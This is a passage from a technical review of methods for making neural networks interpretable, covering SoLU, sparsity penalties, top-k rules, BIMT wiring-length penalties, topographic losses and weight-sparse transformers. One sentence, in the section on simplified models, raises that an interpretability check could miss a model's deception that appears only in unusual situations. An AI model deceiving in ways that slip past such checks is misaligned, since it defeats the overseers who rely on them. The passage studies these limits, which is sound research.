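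Linsefors (2026) raises a more basic objection in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, arguing that interference would make superposition there too noisy to be worthwhile. If so, SoLU's original loss in performance must have another cause. Cammarata's view that ordinary neurons are mostly readable also suggests that they contain little superposition.

SoLU may also have removed some information instead of hiding it. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) joined the early layers of one small model to the later layers of another and trained only a linear connection between them. They used SoLU and GELU models with three and four layers. At every layer they tried, the loss was higher when early SoLU layers fed later GELU layers than when early GELU layers fed later SoLU layers.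 They suggest that GELU layers may carry more useful information, and conjecture that SoLU reduces the capacity of hidden layers.

The difference does not seem to arise because the connection is hard to train, since joining a SoLU model to itself worked better than joining a GELU model to itself. But a linear connection might fail to recover information that SoLU layers store differently, and the models had at most 13 million parameters. The experiment makes it plausible that some features are lost, but others may still be hidden.

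*The Effect of Activation Functions On Superposition in Toy Models*, a student project, found superposition with SoLU however rare or common the features were. This is weak evidence about hidden neurons in a language model, because the project applied SoLU to the toy network's final output, where it had to reproduce a list of independent numbers. The paper notes that SoLU is poorly suited to that task.

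### Later use and missing repeats

Researchers have continued to use SoLU models because of their reputation for readable neurons. *Neuron to Graph* (2023), which presents an automated method for describing neurons, uses a six-layer SoLU model and states that such models contain more neurons that each represent a single feature. The blinded test supports that claim only for strong activations.

Barez and colleagues suggest, based on the SoLU study, that constraining one part of a network may leave the incentive for superposition in place, and they see this as a reason to constrain the whole network. The toy models support the same expectation, but the SoLU study is weaker evidence for it as long as the role of the hidden features remains unproven.

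Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the blinded comparison. *200 COP in MI: Exploring Polysemanticity and Superposition* (Neel Nanda, 2023) lists repeating it as an open problem, along with finding a better measure and testing whether LayerNorm restores hidden features. Nanda, one of the SoLU researchers, had trained pairs of small SoLU and GELU models from the same starting weights, on the same data in the same order. Researchers could repeat the comparison with these models, showing raters weak as well as strong activations from before and after LayerNorm, to measure how much of the improvement remains in the activations that the next matrix receives.

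## Penalties for sparse or selective activations

SoLU shrinks weak activations but doesn't remove them, so a later LayerNorm can enlarge them again. Stricter methods set most activations to exactly zero, which rescaling can't undo. If a layer stores features in many weak activations, these methods should prevent that.

Ordinary networks already have some activation sparsity, meaning that few neurons are active on any one input. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) notes that it arises even when neither the architecture nor the loss is designed to produce it. The constraints below impose much more sparsity.

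### Three ways to limit active neurons

An L1 penalty adds the total size of the activations h_i to the training loss:

loss + λ Σ |h_i|

The penalty pushes every active neuron towards zero with the same strength, set by the constant λ, whether its activation is large or small. Suppose a neuron would take the value a without the penalty, and moving it to h adds (h − a)² to the loss. The penalty then reduces the neuron's best value to a − λ/2, or to zero if a is below λ/2.

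Training can lower an L1 activation penalty in a ReLU network without making the activations sparser. If a neuron's incoming weights and bias become ten times smaller and its outgoing weights ten times larger, its penalty falls by 90% and the network's output stays the same. Designers therefore have to limit the size of the weights too.

A top-k rule keeps the k largest activations in a layer at full strength and sets the rest to zero. Even a weak activation is kept if enough of the others are weaker. The gradient, which training uses to update each weight, reaches only the neurons whose activations are kept. A neuron that never makes the top k therefore never improves, and researchers call it dead.

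| Activations without a constraint | L1 penalty, λ = 1 | Top 2 | Top 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 0.4, 0.1) | (2.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | (3, 1, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0, 0) |
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0.4, 0.3, 0, 0) | (0.4, 0, 0, 0) |

### Why one active neuron can still be ambiguous

Bricken and colleagues found polysemantic neurons even when activations were so sparse that only one neuron was active. Such sparsity rules out superposition, because a feature can no longer be a pattern across several neurons.

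Their explanation uses a model with one neuron, which is either on or off. The data contain four equally common features, A, B, C and D, which never occur together, and each is followed by a different token. Language models train on cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts the token after A perfectly but splits its probability evenly among three tokens the rest of the time, for a loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69.

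| The neuron fires on | Cross-entropy loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| A | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| A and B | 0.69 | 0.50 |

The polysemantic neuron gives a lower loss under cross-entropy. Under squared error the two arrangements have equal loss, and if errors about token A count double, the monosemantic neuron has the lower loss, 0.5 compared with 0.625. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) train on squared error, which is one reason Bricken and colleagues adopted them.

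The gap is larger for rare features. In this setup, a neuron that fires on a fraction q of tokens lowers the loss by −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q), which is greatest when q is one half. A neuron that fires only for a feature present in 1% of tokens lowers the loss by 0.056. If it also fired on unrelated features until it was active half the time, it would lower the loss by 0.693, about twelve times as much.

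But the example has too few neurons. With four neurons, one per feature, the loss would be zero and every neuron would be monosemantic. The shortage is severe when only one neuron may fire, because that neuron must encode all the layer's information about the token. To distinguish 20 languages and 50 subjects, such a layer needs 1,000 neurons, one for each combination, while a layer with two active neurons would need only 70, one for each language and one for each subject.

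If layers have fewer neurons than there are distinctions worth making, the argument supports Bricken and colleagues' decision to give up on monosemantic language models. It does not show what would happen with much wider layers. It also has little bearing on ordinary networks, where other neurons can resolve the ambiguity and where Shone and Dunlap rarely found a neuron adding two unrelated concepts at once.

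In the example, the constraint removes superposition, but the neuron still mixes A and B. The network makes errors because it can't distinguish A from B, and nothing has moved to a less visible place.

### Toy models that became monosemantic at no cost

Some toy networks have monosemantic and polysemantic solutions that work equally well. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Adam Jermyn, Nicholas Schiefer and Evan Hubinger used a fixed random matrix to compress 512 features, about eight of them present at a time, into 64 numbers. They then trained a layer of 1,024 ReLU neurons to recover the features. To classify the neurons, they presented the features one by one and called a neuron monosemantic if a single feature caused more than 99.9% of its total response.

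Researchers trained copies of a network with different learning rates, which set the size of each training step. All the copies reached the same loss. At the highest rate, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the other four had nearly monosemantic neurons. At low rates, many neurons fired for most of the features, and the researchers could not work out what those neurons computed.

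The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, which suppress weak interference, so the researchers started new networks with biases of about −1. At first no neuron fires, which leaves training without a gradient. They therefore let the biases drift slowly towards zero until neurons began to fire. These networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate, with about the same loss as before. The best L1 penalty gave similar results, but a stronger one raised the loss and a weaker one left more polysemantic neurons.

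Each of these networks still had 65 polysemantic neurons, one more than the 64 numbers in its input. Networks with 32 inputs had 33, and those with 128 had 130. The polysemantic neurons have positive biases that keep them above zero most of the time, so together they act almost like a plain matrix, a low-rank approximation to the identity. The identity would return all 512 features unchanged, but with only 64 numbers available, the neurons can return only a weakened copy of each feature mixed with a little of the others. An exact projection onto 64 dimensions would return, on average, 64/512 (0.125) of a feature's strength. The measured values were between 0.09 and 0.16.

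The faint copy is useful because a monosemantic neuron outputs zero for any weak signal, even though a weak signal sometimes reflects a real feature. The best guess for the feature's value is therefore slightly above zero, and the polysemantic neurons together supply the difference. Their joint effect is simple, although interpreting them one at a time would be hopeless.

This is the clearest case of an activation constraint removing hidden complexity. Two networks of the same size performed the same task equally well, but one lacked most of the tangled neurons found in the other. The tangled neurons that remained represented no features that were missing from the other neurons.

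However, the layer had twice as many neurons as features. In networks with 256 to 512 neurons, the negative biases raised the loss slightly. Above 512 they lowered it, and most additional neurons became monosemantic. A second neuron for the same feature lets the network estimate that feature's strength more accurately. The extra width requires more computation. Deleting connections at random to reduce this raised the loss so much that ordinary layers did better for the same amount of computation.

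The method was also fragile, since negative starting biases alone did not reliably work when the task was to compute absolute values. All these networks were trained on squared error, so the results don't contradict the cross-entropy argument.

### Rewarding and penalising class selectivity

Image classifiers offer another way to make neurons specialise. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, rewarded or penalised units for responding to one class of image more than to others. A unit here is one feature map, a grid of neurons that look for the same pattern in different parts of the image. Its selectivity is

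(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is its average activation for its favourite class and μ_rest its average for all the others. A unit that averages 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. The researchers added the mean selectivity of all units to the loss, multiplied by a constant whose sign decided between reward and penalty, and trained 20 networks for each setting.

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested. An 18-layer network scored 51.57% on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, with no reward or penalty for selectivity, and about 25% with the strongest reward. Penalising selectivity raised accuracy to 53.60% as mean selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22, but accuracy was back at its original level when selectivity reached 0.12.

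The penalised networks might have kept their selectivity in combinations of units, which the penalty did not act on directly. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this in two ways. First, they compared networks using a measure that ignores rotations and other reversible linear changes. Penalised networks differed more from normal networks than from each other, so the penalty had done more than rotate the selectivity into combinations of units. Second, they searched each layer for the most selective linear combination of its units, and found that stronger penalties made even this combination less selective.

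These results are evidence against simple relocation, except near the output. In the last two convolutional layers, the best combination stayed about equally selective however strong the penalty was. Some of this is unavoidable, because the output layer computes the class from what those layers pass on. Both tests detect only linear changes, so they could miss selectivity stored in a more complicated form.

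Rewarding class selectivity to make neurons readable reduces accuracy. Class selectivity is a poor measure of whether a neuron has one meaning. A unit that detects wheels may be monosemantic, but it responds to cars, buses and bicycles, so the reward discourages it. This may be why accuracy fell so much. The reward also did not make units sparse, since most were still active on at least 80% of images after accuracy had fallen. Sparsity itself seems to help more. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports that an L1 penalty on activations made neurons more specific, less polysemantic and less redundant.

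### Language models with a top-k rule

In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) applied a top-k rule to the vector that passes from one layer to the next. They kept 64 of its 1,024 or 2,048 coordinates, phased the rule in over the first fifth of training, and left the last two layers unconstrained.

Coordinates in the constrained layers responded to a narrower range of tokens than in ordinary models. This may be partly automatic, because a coordinate that is zero most of the time will respond to fewer tokens whatever it represents. But adding a constant to a coordinate that responded to "work" made the model write about power plants and engines, so the model uses that coordinate.

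In the larger 24-layer model, perplexity worsened from 9.33 to 11.63, close to the 11.76 of an ordinary model half as wide. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 64% to 33%, although the designers describe accuracy on tests other than perplexity as largely unharmed. The narrower ordinary model scored 56% on ARC-Easy despite having nearly the same perplexity. These accuracies need checking, since the paper lists an identical set of six scores for models with different settings.

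In an eight-layer version, leaving the two layers unconstrained removed about two thirds of the loss that the rule had added. Coordinates in those two layers also responded to a much wider range of tokens than coordinates in the layers just before them. This is consistent with complexity having moved into the unconstrained layers, but late layers in ordinary models respond broadly too.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) constrained the MLP neurons instead, in five-layer models trained on simple children's stories. Their main model has 8,192 neurons per layer, at most eight of which are active on a token. To measure readability, they had a language model describe a neuron from its strongest activations, then use the description to guess which of 20 new passages would activate it. Random guessing would score 0.5.

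| Model | MLP neurons per layer | Readability score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, smallest | 256 | 0.565 |
| Ordinary, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Ordinary, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 0.866 |

Width alone explains little of the gain. But the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as an ordinary model with the same loss, and it must compute the input to all 8,192 before picking the top eight. Dead neurons limit how much wider the model can usefully be made. They made up 3.5% of the neurons in the main model and 23% in a model twice as wide, even though the researchers regularly restarted inactive neurons during training.

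The score favours strong activations because the test picked active passages in proportion to how strongly the neuron fired. This can overstate how well neurons do overall. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tested neurons against the features of a transcoder, a sparse network trained to imitate an MLP layer. The neurons scored about as well as the features when only the strongest activations counted, but noticeably worse across the full range. The top-eight rule deletes most weak activations, so the problem may be smaller in the sparse model.

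These models were trained with cross-entropy loss, so neurons can be fairly readable under that loss if there are enough of them for the training text. Children's stories need far fewer distinctions than general text, and Korznikov and colleagues say that abstract reasoning and world knowledge are beyond a model of this size.

They also looked for small groups of MLP neurons that could reproduce a prediction without the other MLP neurons. For 14 of 15 prompts, 50 neurons or fewer kept at least 95% of the probability of the expected word, and the median was 12. The procedure switched off only MLP neurons, so these circuits don't explain what the attention heads contribute.

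In a final experiment, the researchers trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. It reproduced the outputs with an error of about 8%, but its neurons were polysemantic again. One responded to body parts, verbs after "they" and expressions of time. About 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of what a typical dense neuron responded to, although features that often occur together may inflate that count. Most of what the sparse layer computes therefore fits into an eighth of the neurons, in a form that people can't read. Within the MLP layers, the constraint is best described as making the model use extra width to represent its features in a readable form.

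## Penalties for long connections

Activation sparsity limits how many neurons are active at once, but each neuron may still connect to every neuron in the next layer. Someone who knows what every neuron responds to would still have to trace thousands of connections to learn how the network computes an answer. In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) proposed Brain-Inspired Modular Training (BIMT), which, unlike ordinary training, penalizes long connections. They conjecture that brains are so modular because long nerve fibres take energy, space and time.

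### Positions, lengths and swaps

BIMT first gives each neuron a position. In the simplest version, each layer is a row of evenly spaced neurons, and neighbouring rows are a distance y apart. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out that these positions are only bookkeeping, not physical locations in a chip.

A connection between neurons at horizontal positions x and x′ has the length

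d = A|x − x′| + y

and training lowers the loss

prediction loss + λ (Σ d|w| + Σ y|b|)

where w stands for the weights, b for the biases and λ for the strength of the penalty. If A is zero, all connections between neighbouring rows have the same length, and the formula becomes an ordinary L1 penalty that favours small weights without regard to distance.

Every so often, training also swaps neurons within a layer. The algorithm ranks them by the total size of their incoming and outgoing weights. For each of the top neurons, it then tries every other position in the layer and makes the swap that lowers the penalty most.

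Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs. Each pair has one member on the left and one on the right, a distance of 1 apart. With A = 2 and y = 0.1, a vertical connection has length 0.1 and a diagonal one has length 2.1. Hidden neuron P is on the right but mainly links the left input to the left output. Hidden neuron Q is on the left but links the right input to the right output.

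| Connection | Size of weight | Cost before the swap | Cost after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left input to P | 2 | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| P to left output | 1 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Right input to Q | 1 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Q to right output | 3 | 6.3 | 0.3 |
| Right input to P | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| Total | 7.5 | 14.75 | 1.75 |

Swapping P and Q, along with all their weights, reduces the penalty by 88% and leaves every output unchanged. The connection from the right input to P is now diagonal, so the penalty pushes it towards zero 21 times as hard. Unless that connection helps the predictions a lot, it will disappear, leaving two separate modules. Adjusting the weights in small steps might never make this swap, because training would have to weaken useful connections and rebuild them elsewhere, making the predictions worse in the meantime.

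### What the diagrams revealed

Liu and colleagues tested BIMT on small problems, most of which took minutes on a laptop processor.

| Task | Measure | Ordinary training | BIMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two formulas with no inputs in common | Loss | 0.0058 | 0.0074 |
| Three sums of squares | Loss | 0.000011 | 0.000085 |
| Distance between two points | Loss | 0.00012 | 0.0013 |
| Separating two crescents of points | Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
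| Addition with remainders (modulo 59) | Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Combining reorderings of four objects | Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Linear regression from one example | Loss | 0.000072 | 0.00018 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Accuracy | 98.5% | 98.0% |

The researchers call the drop in performance modest, which is fair for accuracy. The loss stayed small in absolute terms, but it rose nearly eightfold on the sums of squares and elevenfold on the distance formula.

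Some of the network diagrams showed the structure of the problem. The network for the two unrelated formulas split into two parts with no visible connection between them. For the sums of squares, one layer had three active neurons, one for each square. The network for the distance formula passed everything through one neuron whose value closely tracked the quantity under the square root. The network that separated the crescents kept only six useful hidden neurons, few enough for the researchers to write it out as a formula and check that deleting any one connection caused errors.

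The diagrams make the networks look sparser than they are. They include every weight, but a line's thickness depends on the weight's size relative to the largest in the layer, and most lines are too thin to see. Many of these weak connections could together represent a feature, as the weak activations in a SoLU layer might. For one small regression problem, Liu and colleagues deleted weights in order, starting with the smallest. With the same number of weights remaining, the BIMT network had a lower loss than one trained with a plain L1 penalty, which suggests that its performance depended mostly on a few strong connections. BIMT therefore probably removed some redundant connections there, though the network also made slightly larger errors than an ordinary one.

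### Tidy diagrams that needed more analysis

The network for addition modulo 59 adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59. Its diagram resembles a tree with three roots, which suggests three independent modules. When the researchers removed one module at a time, accuracy fell from 100% to 15%, 29% or 34%. These large drops suggest that each module supplies only part of the evidence, which the diagram couldn't have shown. The researchers compare the modules to voters whose majority corrects errors, but if each module usually had the right answer on its own, removing one should have lowered accuracy much less.

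The wiring was also unstable. Adding random noise of about one millionth to the starting weights changed much of the wiring between the second hidden layer and the output. A diagram therefore describes one trained network, and another network may solve the same task with different wiring.

For the reorderings of four objects, the network used exactly nine neurons to represent its inputs. This number fits a mathematical theory of such networks, because 3 × 3 matrices, which have nine entries, can represent these reorderings. One neuron had a clear role, giving +1 for even reorderings and −1 for odd ones. But when Liu and colleagues fitted a linear formula from the matrix entries to the nine activations, the best fit left 56% of the activations' squared size unexplained. They suspect that the network combines several representations, but they did not work out how.

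They also trained a two-layer transformer on a simple regression task. The model was given one example, x₁ and y₁ = wx₁, and had to multiply a new number by the same w. Few neurons were active, and several of them were related to w, but none determined it alone. Pairs of neurons encoded w along curves, so someone looking for a single neuron or direction that represented it would have missed it.

### Visual simplicity and computational legibility

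A network is visually simple if its diagram has only a few short lines. It is computationally legible if someone can state what each unit does and use that to predict the network's behaviour on new inputs.

One of the BIMT modules computes x² for inputs between −1 and 1. Liu and colleagues worked out from its few weights that it uses

x² ≈ −1.33x + 1.84 SiLU(1.53x)

where SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the network's activation function. At x = 1 the formula gives 0.98, close enough for the label "squares its input". At x = 3 it gives about 4.4 instead of 9. Someone who knows the formula could predict this, while someone who has only the diagram and the label could not.

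A short, sparse diagram can also hide two features in one neuron. Suppose the first of two neurons has activation 1 for French text and 2 for legal text. The second neuron subtracts 1 from this activation and applies a ReLU. The second neuron's activation then gives "legal", and the first neuron's activation minus twice the second's gives "French".

| Text | First neuron | Second neuron | "French" output | "Legal" output |
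|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| French | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Legal | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| French and legal | 3 | 2 | −1 | 2 |

If the training data contain no French legal text, this network makes no errors in training. All its connections can be short, but the diagram doesn't show that the size of the first activation distinguishes two features, or that the "French" output fails on a French contract.

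A length penalty would not favour this arrangement if all the connections were equally short. Two separate neurons would need a total weight of 4, compared with 8 here. But if both features had to travel a long way, one long connection that carried both might incur about half the penalty of two. Penalising length could then encourage features to share neurons. None of the BIMT studies tests this hypothesis.

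### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

People often understand a network through a simplified version of it, which may be accurate only for familiar inputs. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens with small transformers in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained two-layer models on sequences of nested brackets with 20 bracket types, up to ten levels deep. To close a bracket correctly, a model has to find the most recent one that is still open. The models were almost always right, even on bracket arrangements absent from the training data, but only about 75% of the time when the nesting was deeper than in training.

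The researchers then simplified the vectors that determine where the second attention layer attends, keeping only the directions along which they varied most. With four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements, but on unfamiliar ones it often failed where the original succeeded. The strongest directions seem to capture coarse facts, such as whether a bracket is at an odd or even depth, while the original also relies on weaker, finer distinctions.

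Another simplification erred in the opposite direction. The researchers forced the attention layer to put all its attention on the highest-scoring position instead of spreading it. This version matched the original except on deeper nesting, where it did slightly better, so it would have led people to overestimate the original.

Larger models trained on Java code gave similar results. Simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, although deeper nesting within Java made no clear difference. Agreement was worst after simplifying a single attention head that helps copy words from earlier in the text, falling on repeated words to 75% for Java and to as little as 61% for the other languages.

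Friedman and colleagues simplified networks after training, whereas a BIMT diagram shows the weights the network uses. A reader can still make the same error by ignoring the thin lines or summarising a module in a phrase. This error matters for safety. Barez and colleagues ask whether the absence of "deception circuits" in a simplified model shows that the original is safe. It may not, because a simplification checked on ordinary inputs could easily miss deception that occurs only in unusual situations.

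### Tests of what the modules do

*Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) examined whether BIMT helps an automatic search for circuits. Nainani trained five networks on handwritten digits and looked for the neurons that detect closed loops. He copied activations one at a time from a network given an 8 into the same network given a 3, and did the same from a 6 to a 5. He kept the neurons that moved the outputs closest to those for the digit with the loop, then repeated the procedure for straight lines. The table gives the gap between the circuit's outputs and the full network's, so lower is better.

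| Training method | Gap, loops | Gap, straight lines | Circuit sparsity, loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.94 | 7.12 | 86.4% |
| L1 penalty | 2.34 | 1.38 | 95.5% |
| L1 penalty and swaps | 1.95 | 1.69 | 96.3% |
| L1 penalty weighted by distance | 1.80 | 1.47 | 98.2% |
| BIMT (weighted penalty and swaps) | 1.27 | 1.33 | 98.6% |

Most of the improvement comes from the plain L1 penalty. BIMT does better than L1 on loops, but on straight lines its advantage is far smaller than the margin of error. Even the gain from L1 may be overstated, because shrinking the weights can also shrink a network's outputs and any gap between outputs. The search was at most about 3% faster with BIMT, and training with swaps used almost 1.5 times as much memory.

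It is also unclear whether the circuits detect loops. An 8 differs from a 3, and a 6 from a 5, by extra strokes on the left, so a detector for those strokes would also do well. Nainani warns that networks this sparse might contain only polysemantic neurons, in which case finding a circuit would not explain how it works, and he leaves this question for future work.

Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Growing Brains*, applied BIMT to recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, on 20 tasks modelled on animal experiments. Such networks can form groups of neurons with similar roles even without a length penalty, but the groups have no location. The researchers placed 400 neurons on a square grid and grouped the roughly 100 that mattered by how much their activity varied in each task. With BIMT, but not with a plain L1 penalty, neurons with similar roles ended up much closer together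 than in random rearrangements of the same network.

Here the penalty mainly arranged the neurons so that people could see the kind of groups that ordinary training also produces. On the grid, BIMT networks were more accurate than L1 networks with the same number of active neurons or the same total wiring length. The two methods were about equal when the neurons were in a line, and also on a harder set of 84 tasks.

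In a later study, *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) checked more directly whether a module's apparent role predicts behaviour. They used a length penalty and swaps to train small networks to steer an agent through grid worlds. The networks split into modules that seemed to control movement along different axes. When the researchers disabled modules by setting their parameters to −50, forward and backward moves fell by 83% in one network, and up and down moves fell by 95% in another. In a network with a weaker penalty, disabling one module cut up and down moves by 91%, but disabling the other cut left and right moves by only 42%, so the roles were less separate.

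These modules are legible, at least in simple worlds. By the time they appeared, the networks had lost about 90% or more of their parameters. The agents' success rate had fallen by 0.8% when the task was to reach a particular key, but by 11.4% and 12.5% in two worlds with moving obstacles.

Soligo and colleagues also used a diagram to find a flaw in a network that played the video game Pong. The diagram showed strong connections from the opponent's position. The opponent always followed the ball, so the network had learned to rely on the opponent's position and would have played badly against a different opponent. New networks that didn't receive this input played nearly as well. A simple diagram is therefore useful for noticing which inputs a small network relies on, even if it doesn't explain the computation.

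### Locality in transformers

Liu and colleagues had to make compromises to apply BIMT to a transformer. They removed LayerNorm, which conflicts with sparsity, and they could move a neuron in the residual stream only by moving it in every layer at once. Later researchers mostly used a related constraint that makes neighbouring units behave alike.

*TopoLM* (Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2024) trained a language model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 with a penalty that is lower when nearby units have similar activations. Units that responded more strongly to nouns or verbs formed clear patches. With the penalty, the model's loss rose from 2.966 to 3.075, its score on a grammar test fell from 0.76 to 0.71, and its score on a set of other language tasks rose from 0.65 to 0.68.

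When units had the same positions in every layer, the model kept the penalty low by passing one spatial pattern through the whole network. To prevent this, the researchers shuffled the positions separately for each layer.

Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch (2025), in *Topoformer*, instead restricted connections inside the attention layers to nearby units. Their model produced orderly maps of some differences in meaning, such as whether a sentence was about living or non-living things. But its activations for these two kinds of sentence overlapped heavily, as in ordinary models, and the researchers say polysemantic units remain a problem.

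The most direct test used image models. In *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026) trained networks with a version of TopoLoss, a penalty that encourages spatial organisation. Deb, Deb and Murty (2025) had introduced TopoLoss for vision and language models in *TopoNets*. For each class of image, Ranka and colleagues found the 16 most active units and copied their activations into the network while it processed an image of another class. In ordinary models, this changed the outputs 1.68 times as much as copying 16 random units. With a strong penalty, the ratio was 2.79, while accuracy fell from 61.2% to 59.6%.

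The units became no more selective for one class, with an average score of 0.236 compared with 0.234. Like other class selectivity measures, this score can miss features that several classes share. The 16 units were only about 6% closer together than in ordinary models, so the penalty concentrated influence on the outputs more than it concentrated units in space. Ranka and colleagues also report that an SAE needed 11% fewer active features to describe the constrained model. This is weak evidence that superposition decreased, partly because the drop in accuracy may explain the difference. The counts are also puzzling because they exceed 1,100 active features, while the paper describes the SAE as keeping only 32.

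None of these transformer studies tracked individual features across matched models with and without the penalty, so they don't show where features went. In a transformer trained with BIMT, the residual connections would be an obvious place to look. They have no weights, so they can carry features between layers without adding to the penalty.

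## Transformers with almost all weights set to zero

BIMT leaves many weak connections, but a connection with a weight of exactly zero can't carry any signal. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models at OpenAI with as few as one nonzero weight in 1,000. For a few simple behaviours, they could then write down nearly every step from input to output.

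### Training with few connections

The models follow the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and predict Python code. Most have eight layers and a residual stream with 2,048 coordinates, which the researchers call channels. After each training step, the procedure keeps only the largest weights in every matrix and sets the others to zero. Training still updates every weight, so a zeroed weight can return if its update is larger than one of the surviving weights. The number of nonzero weights falls gradually over the first half of training, which makes the networks much easier to train.

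The models' activations are also mildly sparse. At each point where a layer reads, computes or writes, only the largest quarter are kept. A much tighter limit worsened the trade-off between performance and readability.

Like BIMT's penalty, the weight limit doesn't affect the residual connections. The researchers also exempted a dense table that raises or lowers the probability of each token based on the token before it. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries. Without it, the sparse weights would have to store which tokens often follow which. The researchers deliberately moved this information out of the constrained part and into a table where every entry has an obvious meaning.

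### Finding the circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, each with two possible answers. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it. A circuit's nodes are neurons, attention channels, and places where a layer reads or writes one residual channel, and its edges are the nonzero weights between nodes.

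The search, called pruning, gives every node a switch. A node that is switched off no longer responds to the input and stays at its average activation over the training data, a method known as mean ablation. The model's own weights stay fixed while the search adjusts the switches to lower

task loss + c × (number of nodes switched on)

where c sets the price of a node. The target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer. As a check, the researchers also did the reverse and switched off only the circuit. The rest of the model then did the task badly.

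### Closing a quotation mark

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the token that opens the string. One is active for either kind of quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

An attention head in a later layer uses the outputs of both neurons to predict the closing mark. Attention heads compare a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, attend most where the two match, and copy a value from there. In this circuit the query is constant, the first neuron supplies the key, and the second supplies the value. The head therefore attends mostly to the opening mark and copies a positive or negative number from it to the end of the string. The sign determines which closing mark becomes more likely.

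The constant query is a simplification. When the researchers fixed the query across the full range of training text, the loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they deleted the head's output. The description is good but leaves out something the head does elsewhere. Some of the circuit's nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code. Its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges, and closing strings uses only 9 of them.

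### Counting brackets with an average

A second circuit predicts whether a Python list should end with one closing bracket or two. One attention channel detects opening brackets. Its head attends equally to all earlier tokens, so it writes the detector's average over the text so far to a single residual channel. A larger average means deeper nesting. A later head predicts two brackets if the average exceeds a threshold.

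The circuit's mistakes are predictable because it computes an average rather than a count. Suppose each opening bracket contributes 1, every other token contributes 0, and the threshold is 0.15.

| Text before the prediction | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Predicted ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One bracket (right) |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two brackets (right) |
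| Longer nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | One bracket (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two brackets (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues found both kinds of error in the full model as well as in the pruned circuit. This is better evidence than a low task loss because they used the circuit to predict behaviour on inputs not used to find it. Dense models of similar ability also made errors on long lists. They may use the same method, although long inputs could cause errors for other reasons.

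Labelling the residual channel "inside a list" would omit how the model distinguishes one level of nesting from two, which depends on the size of the activation. To simplify their description, the researchers also removed a second attention layer that amplifies the depth signal and scaled up the first layer's output instead. They warn that such rescaling can hide superposition. To check for this, they replaced the second layer's contribution with a fixed multiple of the first layer's, plus a constant. This raised the loss on general code by 0.0007, compared with 0.004 when they deleted the contribution. Most of the second layer's contribution was therefore redundant, but about a sixth of its effect on the loss was not.

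In a third circuit, which tracks a variable's type, one head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it. A later head searches for that name and copies the type from there. The researchers could only partly explain this circuit. They had chosen all three tasks because the circuits looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

### Circuit size and cost

At equal loss on general code, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as a dense model's. Part of this gap comes from how edges are counted. Pruning removes nodes, and in a dense model nearly every pair of nodes in neighbouring layers has an edge between them. If ten nodes feed ten others, the dense circuit has 100 edges, some of which may be too weak to matter. A comparison that also removed weak edges from the dense circuits would be fairer.

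At a fixed width, models with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits but made worse predictions. Making a model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made its circuits smaller and its predictions better. Each neuron in the wider model has fewer connections, and training can choose among more wiring patterns, which themselves carry information. Training on more text also improved predictions, but it generally made the circuits larger.

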